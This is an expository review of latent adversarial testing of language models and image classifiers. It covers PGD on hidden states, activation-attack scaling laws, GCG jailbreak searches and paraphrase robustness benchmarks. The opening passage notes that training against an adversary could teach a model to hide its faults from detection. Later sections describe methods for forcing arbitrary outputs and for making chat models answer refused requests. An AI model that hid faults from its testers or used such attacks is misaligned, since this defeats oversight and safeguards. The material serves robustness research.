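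Another worry was that the relevant computations might be so scrambled that no simple change to the activations controls the behaviour. Jermyn thought this unlikely in models that aren't deceptive, but conceded that training against the adversary could push a model's faults just beyond what the adversary can find. A commenter on Hubinger's post had similarly objected that penalizing detected bad behaviour could train a model to hide it. An unsuccessful search is therefore weaker evidence about a model trained against the same kind of search.

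Ordinary testing can support a numerical estimate of the chance of later failures, which an unsuccessful search can't. Hubinger assumed that a model behaves acceptably with a fixed but unknown probability on each use, and that all values of that probability are equally likely before testing. If the model behaves acceptably in n independent tests, the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is m/(n + m + 1). After 10,000 tests without a failure, that chance is about 1% for the next 100 uses and about 50% for the next 10,000. The formula holds only if the tests and the later uses come from the same distribution. PGD steps are not random samples of what users will ask, so no number of them gives such an estimate.

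### Failures that no input can cause

A successful search can also mislead. Suppose the input is a single number x, and the lower part of the network turns it into the hidden state (x, x²). The reachable states then form a parabola in a two-dimensional space. Suppose also that the model fails whenever the second number is below −0.1. A search that perturbs the hidden state can find this failure, but no input can cause it, because x² is never negative.

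The input 0.5 produces the state (0.5, 0.25). If a tester adds the perturbation (0, −0.4), the state becomes (0.5, −0.15) and the model fails. PGD would easily find such a failure, since any ε above 0.35 allows one. But no real input x can cause it, because the state's second coordinate is x², which is never negative.

Clipping each number to its own usual range would rule out this particular failure, since the second number never falls below 0 on real inputs, but it does not work in general. Suppose instead that the model fails when the first number exceeds the second by more than 0.3. On real inputs the difference is x − x², which is never more than 0.25, so the model never fails. Adding (0.05, −0.05) to the state (0.5, 0.25) gives (0.55, 0.20), where the difference is 0.35 and the model fails. The perturbation has a length of only 0.07, and both numbers stay within their usual ranges,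 so clipping would not change them, even though no real input produces that combination.

### Turning a perturbed state back into text

In the parabola example, anyone can square the first number to check whether a state is reachable. Recent work gives a comparable check for language models.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts produce different hidden states at the final position with probability one over the random initial weights. The proof treats the squared distance between the two states as a function of the weights. In transformers with common smooth activation functions, such as GELU, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that has probability zero at initialization. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first case by constructing weights that separate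 the two prompts, then showed that gradient training does not move the weights into the probability-zero set. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state.

The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers store rounded ones. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that quantization, which rounds a model's numbers coarsely, can make two states coincide. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) raises the same caveat and extends the result to the model's output probabilities. The model therefore almost surely produces different probabilities for two wordings of a question, even if the difference is too small to change the answer.

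If each hidden state comes from only one prompt, one can in principle recover the prompt from the state. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that the difficulty is doing this efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, uses the states at all positions of a layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token and moves to the second position. Recovering a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 small takes at most 502,570 trials, whereas trying every possible prompt of that length would take about 10⁴⁷.

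The same procedure can show that a perturbed state is unreachable. If no token reproduces the state at some position, no prompt produces the whole state.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) applies this idea to activation steering and proves that adding a steering vector at every position almost surely gives states that no prompt produces. Even if someone chooses the vector so that the states match a real prompt's at one position, they almost surely differ at the next. In experiments on three open-weight models, SIPIT found no match for the steered states. Neither the prompts made from the closest tokens nor prompts with many examples added in front produced the steered responses.

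The proof does not carry over directly to latent perturbations, because a tester can choose a different vector for each position. With two prompts of equal length, the tester could add the difference between their hidden states to the first prompt's state and reproduce the second's exactly. But nothing makes a PGD search stop at such a point. The 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts give at most that many isolated points in a space of 7,680 dimensions. A grid with only two values per dimension would have about 10²³¹² points in that space, so the perturbed state will almost never match a real prompt's state exactly.

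A real input can cause the same failure without producing exactly the perturbed state. In the toy model used earlier to illustrate PGD, the search ended at a margin of −0.5, and the margin changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. Every state less than 0.1 from the end point is therefore also a failure, and if any real input produces a state in that region, the model fails on that input. In a large network nobody knows this limit on how fast the margin changes, but a tester can continue the search past the first failure, towards a point where the model fails by a wider margin. All else being equal, more failing states surround such a point.

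A prompt can cause the same behaviour as a steered hidden state even if the hidden state it produces is very different. For example, two prompts with very different hidden states may both lead a model to recommend ibuprofen without a warning. Mishra and colleagues prove that no prompt reproduces the steered hidden states, but this doesn't establish their conclusion that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour.

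### What each result supports

| Result | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds a failure | The model fails at a hidden state within ε of a real one | Some input causes this failure |
| The search finds a failure, and the tester then finds an input that causes it | The model fails on that input | The failure is common in ordinary use |
| The search finds no failure | This search, with these settings, found none | The ball contains no failures |
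| Someone proves that the ball contains no failures | The model does not fail on any input whose state lies in the ball | The model does not fail on inputs with states outside the ball |

### Artefact or warning

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take a failure at an unreachable state. One view is that it is an artefact of the method. Mishra and colleagues compare steering to moving a muscle by external stimulation, which does not show that the person would make that movement naturally. They warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a prompt could have the same effect, particularly when users can reach the model only through text. The parabola examples support this view because the model in them handles every possible input correctly.

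On the other view, which Casper and colleagues share, a failure at an unreachable state can expose a fault that real inputs also trigger. Jermyn's switch is one example. The state that the adversary creates to flip it may be unlike any real one, but the right input would flip it too.

To see how this can happen, suppose the model in the parabola example now fails whenever the second number exceeds 4. Starting from (0.5, 0.25) with ε = 4, a tester finds a failure at (0.5, 4.05), which is unreachable because the square of 0.5 is 0.25. The ball contains no reachable failures, since the nearest reachable state at the threshold, (2, 4), is 4.04 away. Yet the same rule makes the model fail on real inputs, namely every x above 2 or below −2.

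A fault that no input can trigger today may also matter later, because fine-tuning may change the states that the lower layers produce. In the first parabola example, suppose fine-tuning changes the hidden state from (x, x²) to (x, x² − 0.2). The input 0 now produces (0, −0.2), and the model fails on it.

Both views are right about some failures, and a tester cannot tell from the output alone which kind they have found. The direction of the perturbation can help by suggesting which real inputs to check. In the example with the threshold of 4, it shows that a large second number is dangerous, so the tester can run many real inputs and look at those with the largest second number. In the example where the model fails below −0.1, the tester would look for inputs with a negative second number and find none. In a language model, the tester can rank real prompts by how far their hidden states extend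 in the direction of the perturbation, then check the answers to those at the top. Any failure among them is real. If there are none, the fault may be unreachable, or nobody may have tried the right prompt yet. Theory does not predict how often each happens, so researchers have had to measure it by comparing latent attacks with input attacks on the same models.

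## Direct comparisons with attacks on images and text

The first direct comparisons used image classifiers, because a tester can run the same search on their pixels and on their hidden states. Comparisons on language models are less direct because a search over tokens has to work differently from a search over vectors.

### Image classifiers that resist altered pixels

In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) studied whether adversarial training on images altered by PGD also protects a classifier's hidden layers.

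They ran PGD at one hidden layer after another and measured adversarial accuracy, the percentage of test images that the network labels correctly under attack. On every dataset, accuracy was lower when they perturbed a hidden layer than when they perturbed the pixels. Accuracy generally fell as the perturbed layer got deeper, then recovered somewhat in the last few layers before the output scores.

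Sinha, Singh and colleagues based each layer's bound on the pixel attack. For each test image, they recorded the largest change the attack caused in any single activation of the layer, then averaged these values. They set the bound equal to this average in an earlier version of the paper and proportional to it in the published version.

The bound limits each activation separately instead of limiting the perturbation's length, so it allows larger perturbations than it seems to. Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations, and the pixel attack changes one of them by 1 and the others by 0.1, a shift of length 3.3. The bound lets the latent attack change all 1,000 activations by 1, a shift of length 31.6. The hidden layers' apparent weakness may come partly from this larger allowance and partly from harmful combinations of activations that small pixel changes can't produce, but the experiment does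 not separate the two.

Kumari and colleagues also added random noise at each layer and measured how much the output changed relative to the noise. Noise added to the pixels changed the output less in adversarially trained classifiers than in ordinary ones, but they found no such pattern for noise added to hidden layers. Adversarial training may therefore have made the lower layers suppress harmful changes while leaving the upper layers about as sensitive as before. The evidence is indirect, though, because the noise was random rather than adversarial.

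### Turning a hidden-layer failure into an image

The same researchers then used hidden-layer failures to construct altered images. Their method, called Latent Attack, repeats two searches:

1. PGD perturbs the hidden state of the current image until it finds a state f(x) + δ that the upper layers mislabel.
2. A second gradient search changes the pixels to bring the image's own hidden state as close as possible to f(x) + δ, keeping every pixel within the usual bound.

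The next round starts from the new image. If no permitted image produces the state found in step 1, step 2 stops at a nearby state, which the network might not mislabel. Either way, step 2 produces a real image that the tester can run through the unmodified network.

The table compares Latent Attack with ordinary PGD on pixels. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the two CIFAR datasets contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR.

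| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD on pixels | Accuracy under Latent Attack | Layer used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.40% | 92.52% (100 steps) | 90.78% | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.25% | 47.41% (10 steps) | 47.46% | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.38% | 23.01% (10 steps) | 22.87% | 1 |

Each test set has 10,000 images. Latent Attack fooled the MNIST classifier on 174 more images than PGD did and the CIFAR-100 classifier on 14 more, but it fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on 5 fewer. These results are for the best layer on each dataset, so they make the method look slightly better than it is.

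The networks were generally more fragile at deeper layers, yet Latent Attack did best at layers 1 and 2, just above the pixels. Most of the deeper failures probably could not be produced by pixel changes within the allowed bound, since attacks through deeper layers should otherwise have been stronger. Alternatively, such changes may have existed but the pixel search failed to find them, because it has to work back through more layers.

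Later image attacks have mostly tried to produce better adversarial images rather than find weak hidden layers. In *AdvGAN++* (Jandial, Mangla and colleagues, 2019), a network that generates adversarial images succeeded more often when it started from latent features than when it started from the image. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the latent space of a separate network, the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. This autoencoder compresses an image into a shorter code and decodes the code back into pixels. Every code decodes to some image, so the search never ends at a state that no input produces, but it doesn't test the hidden layers of the classifier under attack.

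### How many output tokens one vector controls

The main comparison for language models is Fort's *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023). Fort measured how much of a model's output an attacker can control by changing the vectors of a few input tokens, then tried to achieve the same by replacing the tokens themselves.

In each run, Fort drew a random sequence of tokens as the prompt and another as the target. He added a perturbation to the embeddings of the first *a* tokens in the prompt and optimized it with Adam to make the model more likely to continue with the target. The search ran for up to 300 steps, stopping early if the most likely continuation matched the target exactly. He repeated this for longer and longer targets and recorded the length, *t*, at which the success rate fell to 50%.

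This length grew in proportion to the number of perturbed vectors:

t = κ × a.

Fort defines the attack multiplier κ as the number of output tokens that an attacker can dictate through one input vector. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, κ is about 128, so an attacker can dictate about 1,000 tokens by perturbing eight vectors.

The law also holds when Fort restricts the attack. If the attacker can change only a fraction f of each vector's coordinates, or if one perturbation has to work on n prompts at once with a different target for each, then t = κ × f × a / n. With half the coordinates of one vector and two prompts, an attacker controls about 128 × ½ ÷ 2 = 32 tokens after each prompt. (Without the runs on a fraction of the coordinates, Fort's estimate of κ for this model is 119.)

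### The dimension-mismatch hypothesis

Fort expected a linear law because he attributes adversarial examples to a mismatch between input and output dimensions. A typical image classifier has about 150,000 input numbers and 1,000 labels. With so many directions to move in and so few possible outputs, the regions for different labels are likely to lie next to each other almost everywhere, so a small step can cross from one to another. In language models, a researcher can vary both the input and the output, since each extra perturbed vector adds input dimensions and a longer target multiplies the possible outputs.

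He made the comparison in bits. A vector of d coordinates, each stored with p bits, holds d × p bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of size V takes log₂V bits. If an attacker needs χ input bits to control one output bit, then

κ = d × p / (χ × log₂V).

Fort calls χ the attack resistance. In Pythia-70M, each vector has 512 coordinates of 16 bits, or 8,192 bits in total, and specifying one token from the vocabulary of 50,304 takes 15.6 bits. One vector could therefore specify at most 8,192 / 15.6 ≈ 525 tokens. In practice it controlled 24.2, so χ is 525 / 24.2 ≈ 21.7.

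| Model | Parameters | Coordinates per vector (d) | Attack multiplier (κ) | Attack resistance (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
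| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |

Within the Pythia family, resistance stays between 15 and 25 while the number of parameters grows 40-fold. Fort takes this as support for the hypothesis. Across the whole table, however, resistance varies more than threefold, and width is not the only factor. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same size and width, yet an attacker controls nearly twice as many tokens in Phi-1.5. Pythia-2.8B has wider vectors than Pythia-1.4B but gives an attacker less control.

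The hypothesis is also about neighbouring regions, but Fort's experiment didn't measure distance. The counting argument limits how many outputs an attacker can select with a given number of bits, and this limit would hold even in a model where every change of output required a huge perturbation. The linear law therefore fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that the hypothesis explains why small perturbations succeed.

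Fort also placed random tokens between the perturbed vector and the target to test whether the attack weakens with distance. In Pythia-70M, up to about 100 intervening tokens made no visible difference. Beyond that, κ fell in proportion to the logarithm of the distance. With about 2,000 tokens in between, nearly the model's full context, one vector still controlled about 8 output tokens.

### Replacing tokens instead of activations

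For comparison, Fort tested an input attack on Pythia-70M, using prompts of 40 random tokens. His program tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, kept the one that made the target most likely, and moved on to the next position. To succeed half the time, it had to replace 11.7 tokens for a one-token target, 16.7 for a two-token target and 33.4 for a four-token target.

These results give multipliers of 0.085, 0.120 and 0.120. Fort averages them to about 0.12, which means roughly eight replaced tokens per output token. For the same control through activations, an attacker needs about 1/24 of one token's vector. By this measure, the activation attack is about 200 times stronger. (Fort's average gives the least precise estimates the most weight. The usual weighting, which favours precise estimates, gives 0.093, or about eleven replaced tokens per output token.)

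Much of the difference comes from how many bits the attacker can set. A token carries 15.6 bits and its activation vector carries 8,192, about 525 times as many. The activation attack was less than 525 times stronger because it was less efficient per bit, needing 21.7 input bits for each output bit while the token attack needed 8.3. Fort finds this plausible because the model was trained on real tokens, not arbitrary vectors.

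But the comparison assumes that all 16 bits of every activation matter. The last few bits of a number change it so little that the model may not respond to them, and Fort doubts that the model uses all 16. If only 8 bits matter, the activation attack needs 10.8 input bits per output bit. At 6 bits the two attacks are about equally efficient, and at 4 bits the activation attack is more efficient, needing only 5.4. Nobody knows how many bits matter, so the experiment can't show which attack is more efficient. It does show that most of the 200-fold advantage comes from having more numbers to adjust.

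### What the searches cost

Fort's activation search takes at most 300 steps, or about as much computation as 600 forward passes. The exhaustive token search needs 50,304 forward passes for each position. To control one output token half the time, the token search has to fill about 12 positions, which takes roughly 600,000 forward passes, about 1,000 times the computation of an activation search that controls 24 tokens.

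An attack on text doesn't have to search tokens exhaustively, however. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG; Zou and colleagues, 2023) uses the gradient at the token embeddings to choose promising replacements, runs the model on them and keeps the best. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GCG to look for the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a given text. They allowed 200 steps for a prompt of 5 tokens and 20% more each time they had to lengthen it, which gives 288 steps for 15 tokens. If each step tests 500 replacements, that is 144,000 forward passes, about a fifth of the 755,000 needed for an exhaustive search over 15 positions.

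Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, timed both kinds of search on three chat models, trying to make the models answer requests they normally refuse. On Qwen3-4B, a ten-step PGD search on the embeddings handled 0.5 prompts per second, while GCG, a gradient-guided token search, handled 0.1. On Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 0.6 and 0.2. GCG was therefore several times slower than the embedding search, a much smaller gap than in Fort's experiment. The embedding search also succeeded more often on all three models, though the two sets of prompts were not identical.

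An accurate gradient matters much less when searching over tokens than when searching over vectors. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced GCG with a random search that used no gradients, it did only slightly worse. Ciosek and colleagues replaced the exact gradient with a quick linear prediction from a hidden state, which avoids the backward pass. GCG still succeeded about as often and ran roughly twice as fast. In the ten-step embedding search, the same replacement cut the success rate to between a tenth and a third of its former level. GCG tests its proposals on real text before it accepts one, so a poor proposal only wastes some time. The embedding search follows the gradient directly, so errors build up from step to step.

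### Larger models and stronger searches

Fort's largest model had 2.8 billion parameters. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues extended the measurement to 8 billion in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025). They put one adjustable vector in front of the text and optimized it for up to 5,000 steps, until the model reproduced the text with at least 99% of tokens correct. In Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough to reproduce 1,568 tokens of a book. For random words, which the model can't predict from context, the maximum was 792 tokens. Each search took from about a dozen seconds to 20 minutes on one GPU.

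Their results confirm that the number of tokens reproduced grows roughly linearly with the number of vectors. Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens from 32 vectors, or 63 per vector. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector, somewhat fewer than the 512 it reproduced from one.

Attack resistance varies across model families. Applying Fort's formula to Kuratov and colleagues' figures for random words gives a resistance between 13 and 20 for the Pythia models, close to Fort's range, but about 6 for Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. An attacker can use a much larger share of each vector's bits in the newer Llama models. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that better pre-training is part of the reason.

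Measured resistance also depends on the strength of the search. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) started with a target of one token and added another each time the model reproduced the whole target without error. Their vectors supplied an average of 1,639 bits of information about book passages in Pythia-1.4B, while those of Kuratov and colleagues had supplied 793 in the same model. A low multiplier may therefore only mean that the search was weak.

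Tarasov and colleagues also found a flaw in the 99% criterion. It checks each token given the correct tokens before it, so a mistake at the start counts as a single error. When the model generates the text by itself, a wrong first token can make all the later tokens wrong. In one set of tests on three Llama models, vectors that got 99% of tokens right by this criterion got less than 1% right in free generation. With the stricter method, one vector still made Llama-3.1-8B generate 1,438 tokens on average, all correct.

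### Control without natural mistakes

None of these text experiments shows that a small change exposes a mistake the model would make on a real prompt. Fort perturbed the embeddings in all his detailed runs, although he reports that attacks on deeper layers worked equally well in exploratory tests. He used random strings for most prompts and targets, and he set no norm bound. With Adam at his learning rate of 0.1, each coordinate can move by up to about 30 in 300 steps. In a vector of 512 coordinates, that allows a perturbation of length about 680, compared with bounds of 2 and 6 in the training experiments described earlier.

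When the search has this much freedom, reaching a particular answer is very weak evidence of a failure in the model. "Yes, take 400 mg with food" is only about eight tokens long, and a single vector can make Pythia-70M output 24 random tokens. An unbounded search could almost certainly use answer forcing to produce this dangerous advice in a model that always warns about warfarin.

Searches over tokens succeed on fewer kinds of text than searches over vectors. Schwarzschild and colleagues tried to elicit 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens from Pythia models and never found a prompt shorter than the string. They also found none for sentences from news articles published after the models were trained. In Pythia-1.4B, they did find shorter prompts for almost half of the famous quotations they tried, presumably because the model had memorized them. A short prompt that produces a long text is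 therefore evidence about what the model has learned. Kuratov and colleagues could store about as much information in one vector for random words as for real books, so a vector that produces a long text does not provide such evidence.

Vectors optimized to make a model output a given text also disrupt the model's other abilities. Tarasov and colleagues placed such a vector in front of the text it encoded and gave Llama-3.1-8B a multiple-choice test on how the passage continues. Accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, where guessing gives 25%, even though the full text was still in the prompt. On another test, which required the model to write out its answer, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector in the same place barely changed it. This perturbation would have passed the random control described earlier, because the damage depended on the direction the search found.

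A tester can guard against this by adding a second target, a string of random words as long as the dangerous answer. The program searches for a perturbation that produces each target, at the same layer and with the same bound. If it reaches the random words just as easily, the bound is loose enough to force almost any answer, and the tester learns nothing about the model from the dangerous one.

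## Comparison with paraphrases written by another model

A tester can find inconsistent answers like the ones about ibuprofen and warfarin by having another language model write several versions of a question, sending each to the model under test and comparing the answers.

In a search over hidden states, the perturbed state is used as a continuous paraphrase, in place of a reworded prompt. Real paraphrases are a good check on whether this works, because a tester can measure where the paraphrases' hidden states lie and how the answers change.

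### The best and worst of eleven wordings

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, built a test, usually called RobustAlpaca, for this kind of inconsistency. It contains 100 varied requests to a chat assistant. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each, and the researchers reviewed and corrected every one by hand so that it kept the meaning and read naturally. The wordings differ a lot. On average, the number of word edits needed to turn one paraphrase into another is 72% of their length.

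A grader, GPT-4 Turbo, estimated the probability that the tested model's answer was better than GPT-4 Turbo's own. A win-rate of 50 therefore means the two are equally good. To calculate the worst win-rate, the researchers took the lowest of the eleven scores for each request and averaged these over the requests.

| Model | Original wording | Worst wording | Average | Best wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
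| Gemma-1.1-2b | 16.32 | 4.42 | 15.27 | 36.60 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.46 | 5.44 | 19.96 | 39.88 |
| Mistral-7b | 24.56 | 4.22 | 21.82 | 45.26 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 25.61 | 5.42 | 19.52 | 43.54 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 27.48 | 4.83 | 23.97 | 52.05 |
| Gemma-1.1-7b | 29.57 | 8.73 | 31.04 | 62.38 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 32.23 | 9.38 | 29.18 | 54.86 |

Llama-2-70b-chat did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo with the best wording but nearly always lost to it with the worst. Larger models gave better answers on average but were no more consistent. The gap between the best and worst wording was 38 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 45 for the 70-billion-parameter version. All seven models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants.

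Some of this gap would appear even if wording had no effect. A model that samples its words can answer the same prompt differently each time, and graders' scores vary too, so the lowest of eleven scores will normally be below the average. Sending one wording eleven times would control for this. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a similar comparison, with 30 requests in several wordings, 42 models and 20 sampled answers per wording. The average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to different wordings of the same request, so rewording changed the answers only a little more than repeating the same wording did. But similarity is a coarse measure, because two long answers about ibuprofen can be almost identical even if only one mentions bleeding.

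The worst measured performance also depends on how many wordings the tester tries. For Llama-2-70b-chat, it fell from 29.18 with one wording to 13.95 with five, 9.93 with ten and 9.38 with eleven. Cao and colleagues considered ten paraphrases enough because the decline slows, but performance was still falling at eleven wordings, so a twelfth could lower it further.

### Predicting the worst wording

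Cao and colleagues looked for a way to recognize the worst wording in advance, which would let a tester skip the other ten, but they didn't find one.

They first checked whether some wordings are bad for every model. The two Gemma models had the same worst wording for 13% of requests, compared with 9% expected by chance. The three Llama models had the same worst wording for 2% of requests, compared with a little under 1% by chance. Almost no wording was the worst for all seven models.

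They also compared the models' full rankings of the eleven wordings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree. W was 0.238 for all seven models, 0.443 for the three Llama models and 0.548 for the two Gemma models. These figures overstate the agreement, because k models that rank the wordings at random have an average W of 1/k. That is 0.14 for seven models, 0.33 for three and 0.50 for two, so the Gemma models barely exceeded chance.

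The researchers then tested whether features of each model could predict answer quality. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a text, had little or no correlation with answer quality for about 45% of requests. For the rest, positive and negative correlations were about equally common. Asking the model directly didn't help either. When Llama-2-70b-chat had to choose which of two wordings would lead it to a better answer, it was right 53% of the time, or 59% when the choice was between the wordings that led to its best and worst answers.

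In their most relevant test, they trained a small network to score wordings from the hidden states of Llama-2-7b-chat, then had it pick the better of two paraphrases. Its accuracy was close to 50%, both on new paraphrases of requests it had seen in training and on entirely new requests. The hidden states may still encode which paraphrase is better, but in a form that the network could not learn from so few examples. Much of the ranking may also be noise from sampling and grading, which no method could predict.

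### Writing, checking and scoring

Since nobody can pick out the worst wording, a tester has to try many. For RobustAlpaca, GPT-4 wrote 1,000 paraphrases, with instructions to add no information, keep every requirement about content and format, and leave quoted passages unchanged. People then read all 1,000, which would take about 17 hours at a minute each. Each tested model must write 1,100 answers, and the grader must compare each one with a reference answer.

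Paraphrases only have to be written and checked once, though. Cao and colleagues used the same paraphrases for seven models, including ChatGPT, whose weights they didn't have. A latent perturbation changes one model's hidden states, so the tester has to run a new search for each model.

Paraphrases can also make a model's answers more consistent. Cao and colleagues averaged each Llama 2 model's next-token probabilities over all eleven wordings and chose the next token from the average, so every wording led to the same answer. For Llama-2-70b-chat, this raised the worst win-rate from 9.38 to 31.36 but lowered the best from 54.86 to 31.36, and each answer took several times more computation. Letting the models rewrite requests themselves lowered their average win-rates by 10 to 14 points.

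### Distance from the original wording

In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) tested whether the distance between hidden states could help identify wordings that lead to bad answers. They ran Llama-2-13b-chat on RobustAlpaca and scored its answers with a reward model, a network trained to rate answers. For each wording, they recorded the hidden vector at the last token after layer 20 of 40. Then, for each request, they measured the distance between the original wording's vector and that of the paraphrase with the lowest-scoring answer.

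The score tended to drop more when the worst paraphrase was farther away, but the relationship was weak. The Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two sets of numbers, was 0.36, so distance accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ranks. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, then for two requests picked at random, the one with the more distant worst paraphrase would also have the larger drop about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With only 100 requests, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between 0.17 and 0.52.

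The correlation also compares different requests with each other. A tester wants to know which of ten paraphrases of the same request will get the worst answer, but Fu and Barez don't report how often the most distant paraphrase gets the worst answer.

They report that the worst paraphrase was farther from the original, on average, than two paraphrases of the same request were from each other. But GPT-4 wrote all the paraphrases, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble the original. In that case, even a harmless paraphrase would be farther from the original than paraphrases usually are from each other. It would be fairer to compare the worst paraphrase's distance from the original with the distances of the other nine.

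### Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing

Fu and Barez concluded that a model should learn to cope with distant hidden states, and they proposed Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP) to train it to do so. LAP alternates between finding a perturbation and training the model to answer well despite it.

Let J(δ) be the loss on a good answer y when the program adds δ to the hidden state, so that J(0) is the ordinary loss. The search solves

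maximize ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ τ.

The limit τ applies to the change in loss. (Fu and Barez write it as ε, but it is not a norm bound.) PGD can't enforce it by rescaling, because nobody knows in advance which perturbations change the loss by less than τ. They therefore add a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

Λ(δ, λ) = −‖δ‖ + λ × (|J(δ) − J(0)| − τ).

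The program minimizes Λ over δ and maximizes it over λ ≥ 0. If the loss changes by less than τ, the bracket is negative, so the best λ is zero and only −‖δ‖ is left. Minimizing that makes the perturbation longer. If the loss changes by more than τ, a larger λ makes Λ as large as one likes, so the perturbation has to return to where the limit holds. In practice the program alternates between two small updates:

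δ ← δ − η × (gradient of Λ with respect to δ)

log λ ← log λ + α × λ × (J(δ) − J(0) − τ)

η and α are step sizes, and updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive. The second update leaves out the absolute value, so a perturbation that lowers the loss never increases the penalty. After a few rounds, the program fixes δ and updates the model's weights to reduce J(δ). On other, randomly chosen training examples, it does ordinary fine-tuning without a perturbation.

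LAP looks for distant hidden states at which the model does about as well as before, whereas PGD looks for a point where it fails. In the two-number toy model used earlier for PGD, the hidden state is (2, 1), the margin between the right and wrong answers is 3h₁ − 4h₂ = 2, and PGD brings the margin to zero after a distance of 0.4. LAP would instead move in the direction (4, 3)/5, which leaves the margin unchanged. After a distance of 10, the state is (10, 7), the margin is 30 − 28 = 2, and the model still gives the right answer with probability 0.88.

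Fu and Barez limited the loss to preserve the request's meaning, reasoning that a paraphrase doesn't usually raise the loss much. But if a paraphrase makes a model leave out the warning about bleeding, the loss on an answer that includes the warning goes up. The limit therefore excludes failures as well as changes of meaning. This makes LAP unsuitable as a test, although training on states within the limit could still help a model give good answers over a wider region.

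LAP's perturbations in Llama-3-8b were also short, at most about 0.35 units after eight steps, while the worst paraphrases in Llama-2-13b-chat were about 10 to 35 units from the originals. The scale of the hidden states may differ between the two models, but a difference of nearly thirtyfold or more suggests that the search stayed far closer to the original than real paraphrases do. The length grew steadily whether τ was 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10, and λ stayed within about 4% of 0.1, so the step size and the number of steps probably affected the length more than the limit did.

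### What LAP achieved

Fu and Barez compared LAP with four other ways of training:

- Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers.
- Paraphrase augmentation, which adds 10,000 reworded requests to the training data.
- Prompt consistency, which trains the model to give the same answer to a request and its paraphrase.
- Latent adversarial training (LAT), which uses perturbations that raise the loss.

They also tested three methods that use more computation for each answer without changing the fine-tuned model. In self-consistency, the model writes four drafts and picks one. In self-refinement, it rewrites the request before answering. In mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model write drafts and merge them. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers against GPT-4's.

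| Method | Llama-3-8b, worst | Llama-3-8b, average | Mistral-7b, worst | Mistral-7b, average | Llama-2-13b, worst | Llama-2-13b, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44 | 15.39 | 0.01 | 12.62 | 0.04 | 13.24 |
| Paraphrase augmentation | 1.77 | 13.75 | 1.64 | 12.38 | 2.50 | 13.34 |
| Prompt consistency | 3.09 | 11.64 | 1.00 | 10.50 | 1.36 | 12.99 |
| LAT | 2.04 | 14.98 | 1.38 | 12.06 | 2.50 | 13.81 |
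| Self-consistency | 1.01 | 15.22 | 1.85 | 12.25 | 1.77 | 14.81 |
| Self-refinement | 1.00 | 6.74 | 0.00 | 7.40 | 2.50 | 5.64 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 0.00 | 12.19 | 0.00 | 8.18 | 0.00 | 7.82 |
| LAP | 1.99 | 15.48 | 1.59 | 14.05 | 4.01 | 14.08 |

LAP had the highest average win-rate on Llama-3-8b and Mistral-7b, though on Llama-3-8b it beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.09 points. It came third on both models in worst win-rate, the measure it was meant to improve. Prompt consistency, which uses real paraphrases, did best on Llama-3-8b, and paraphrase augmentation was slightly ahead of LAP on Mistral-7b.

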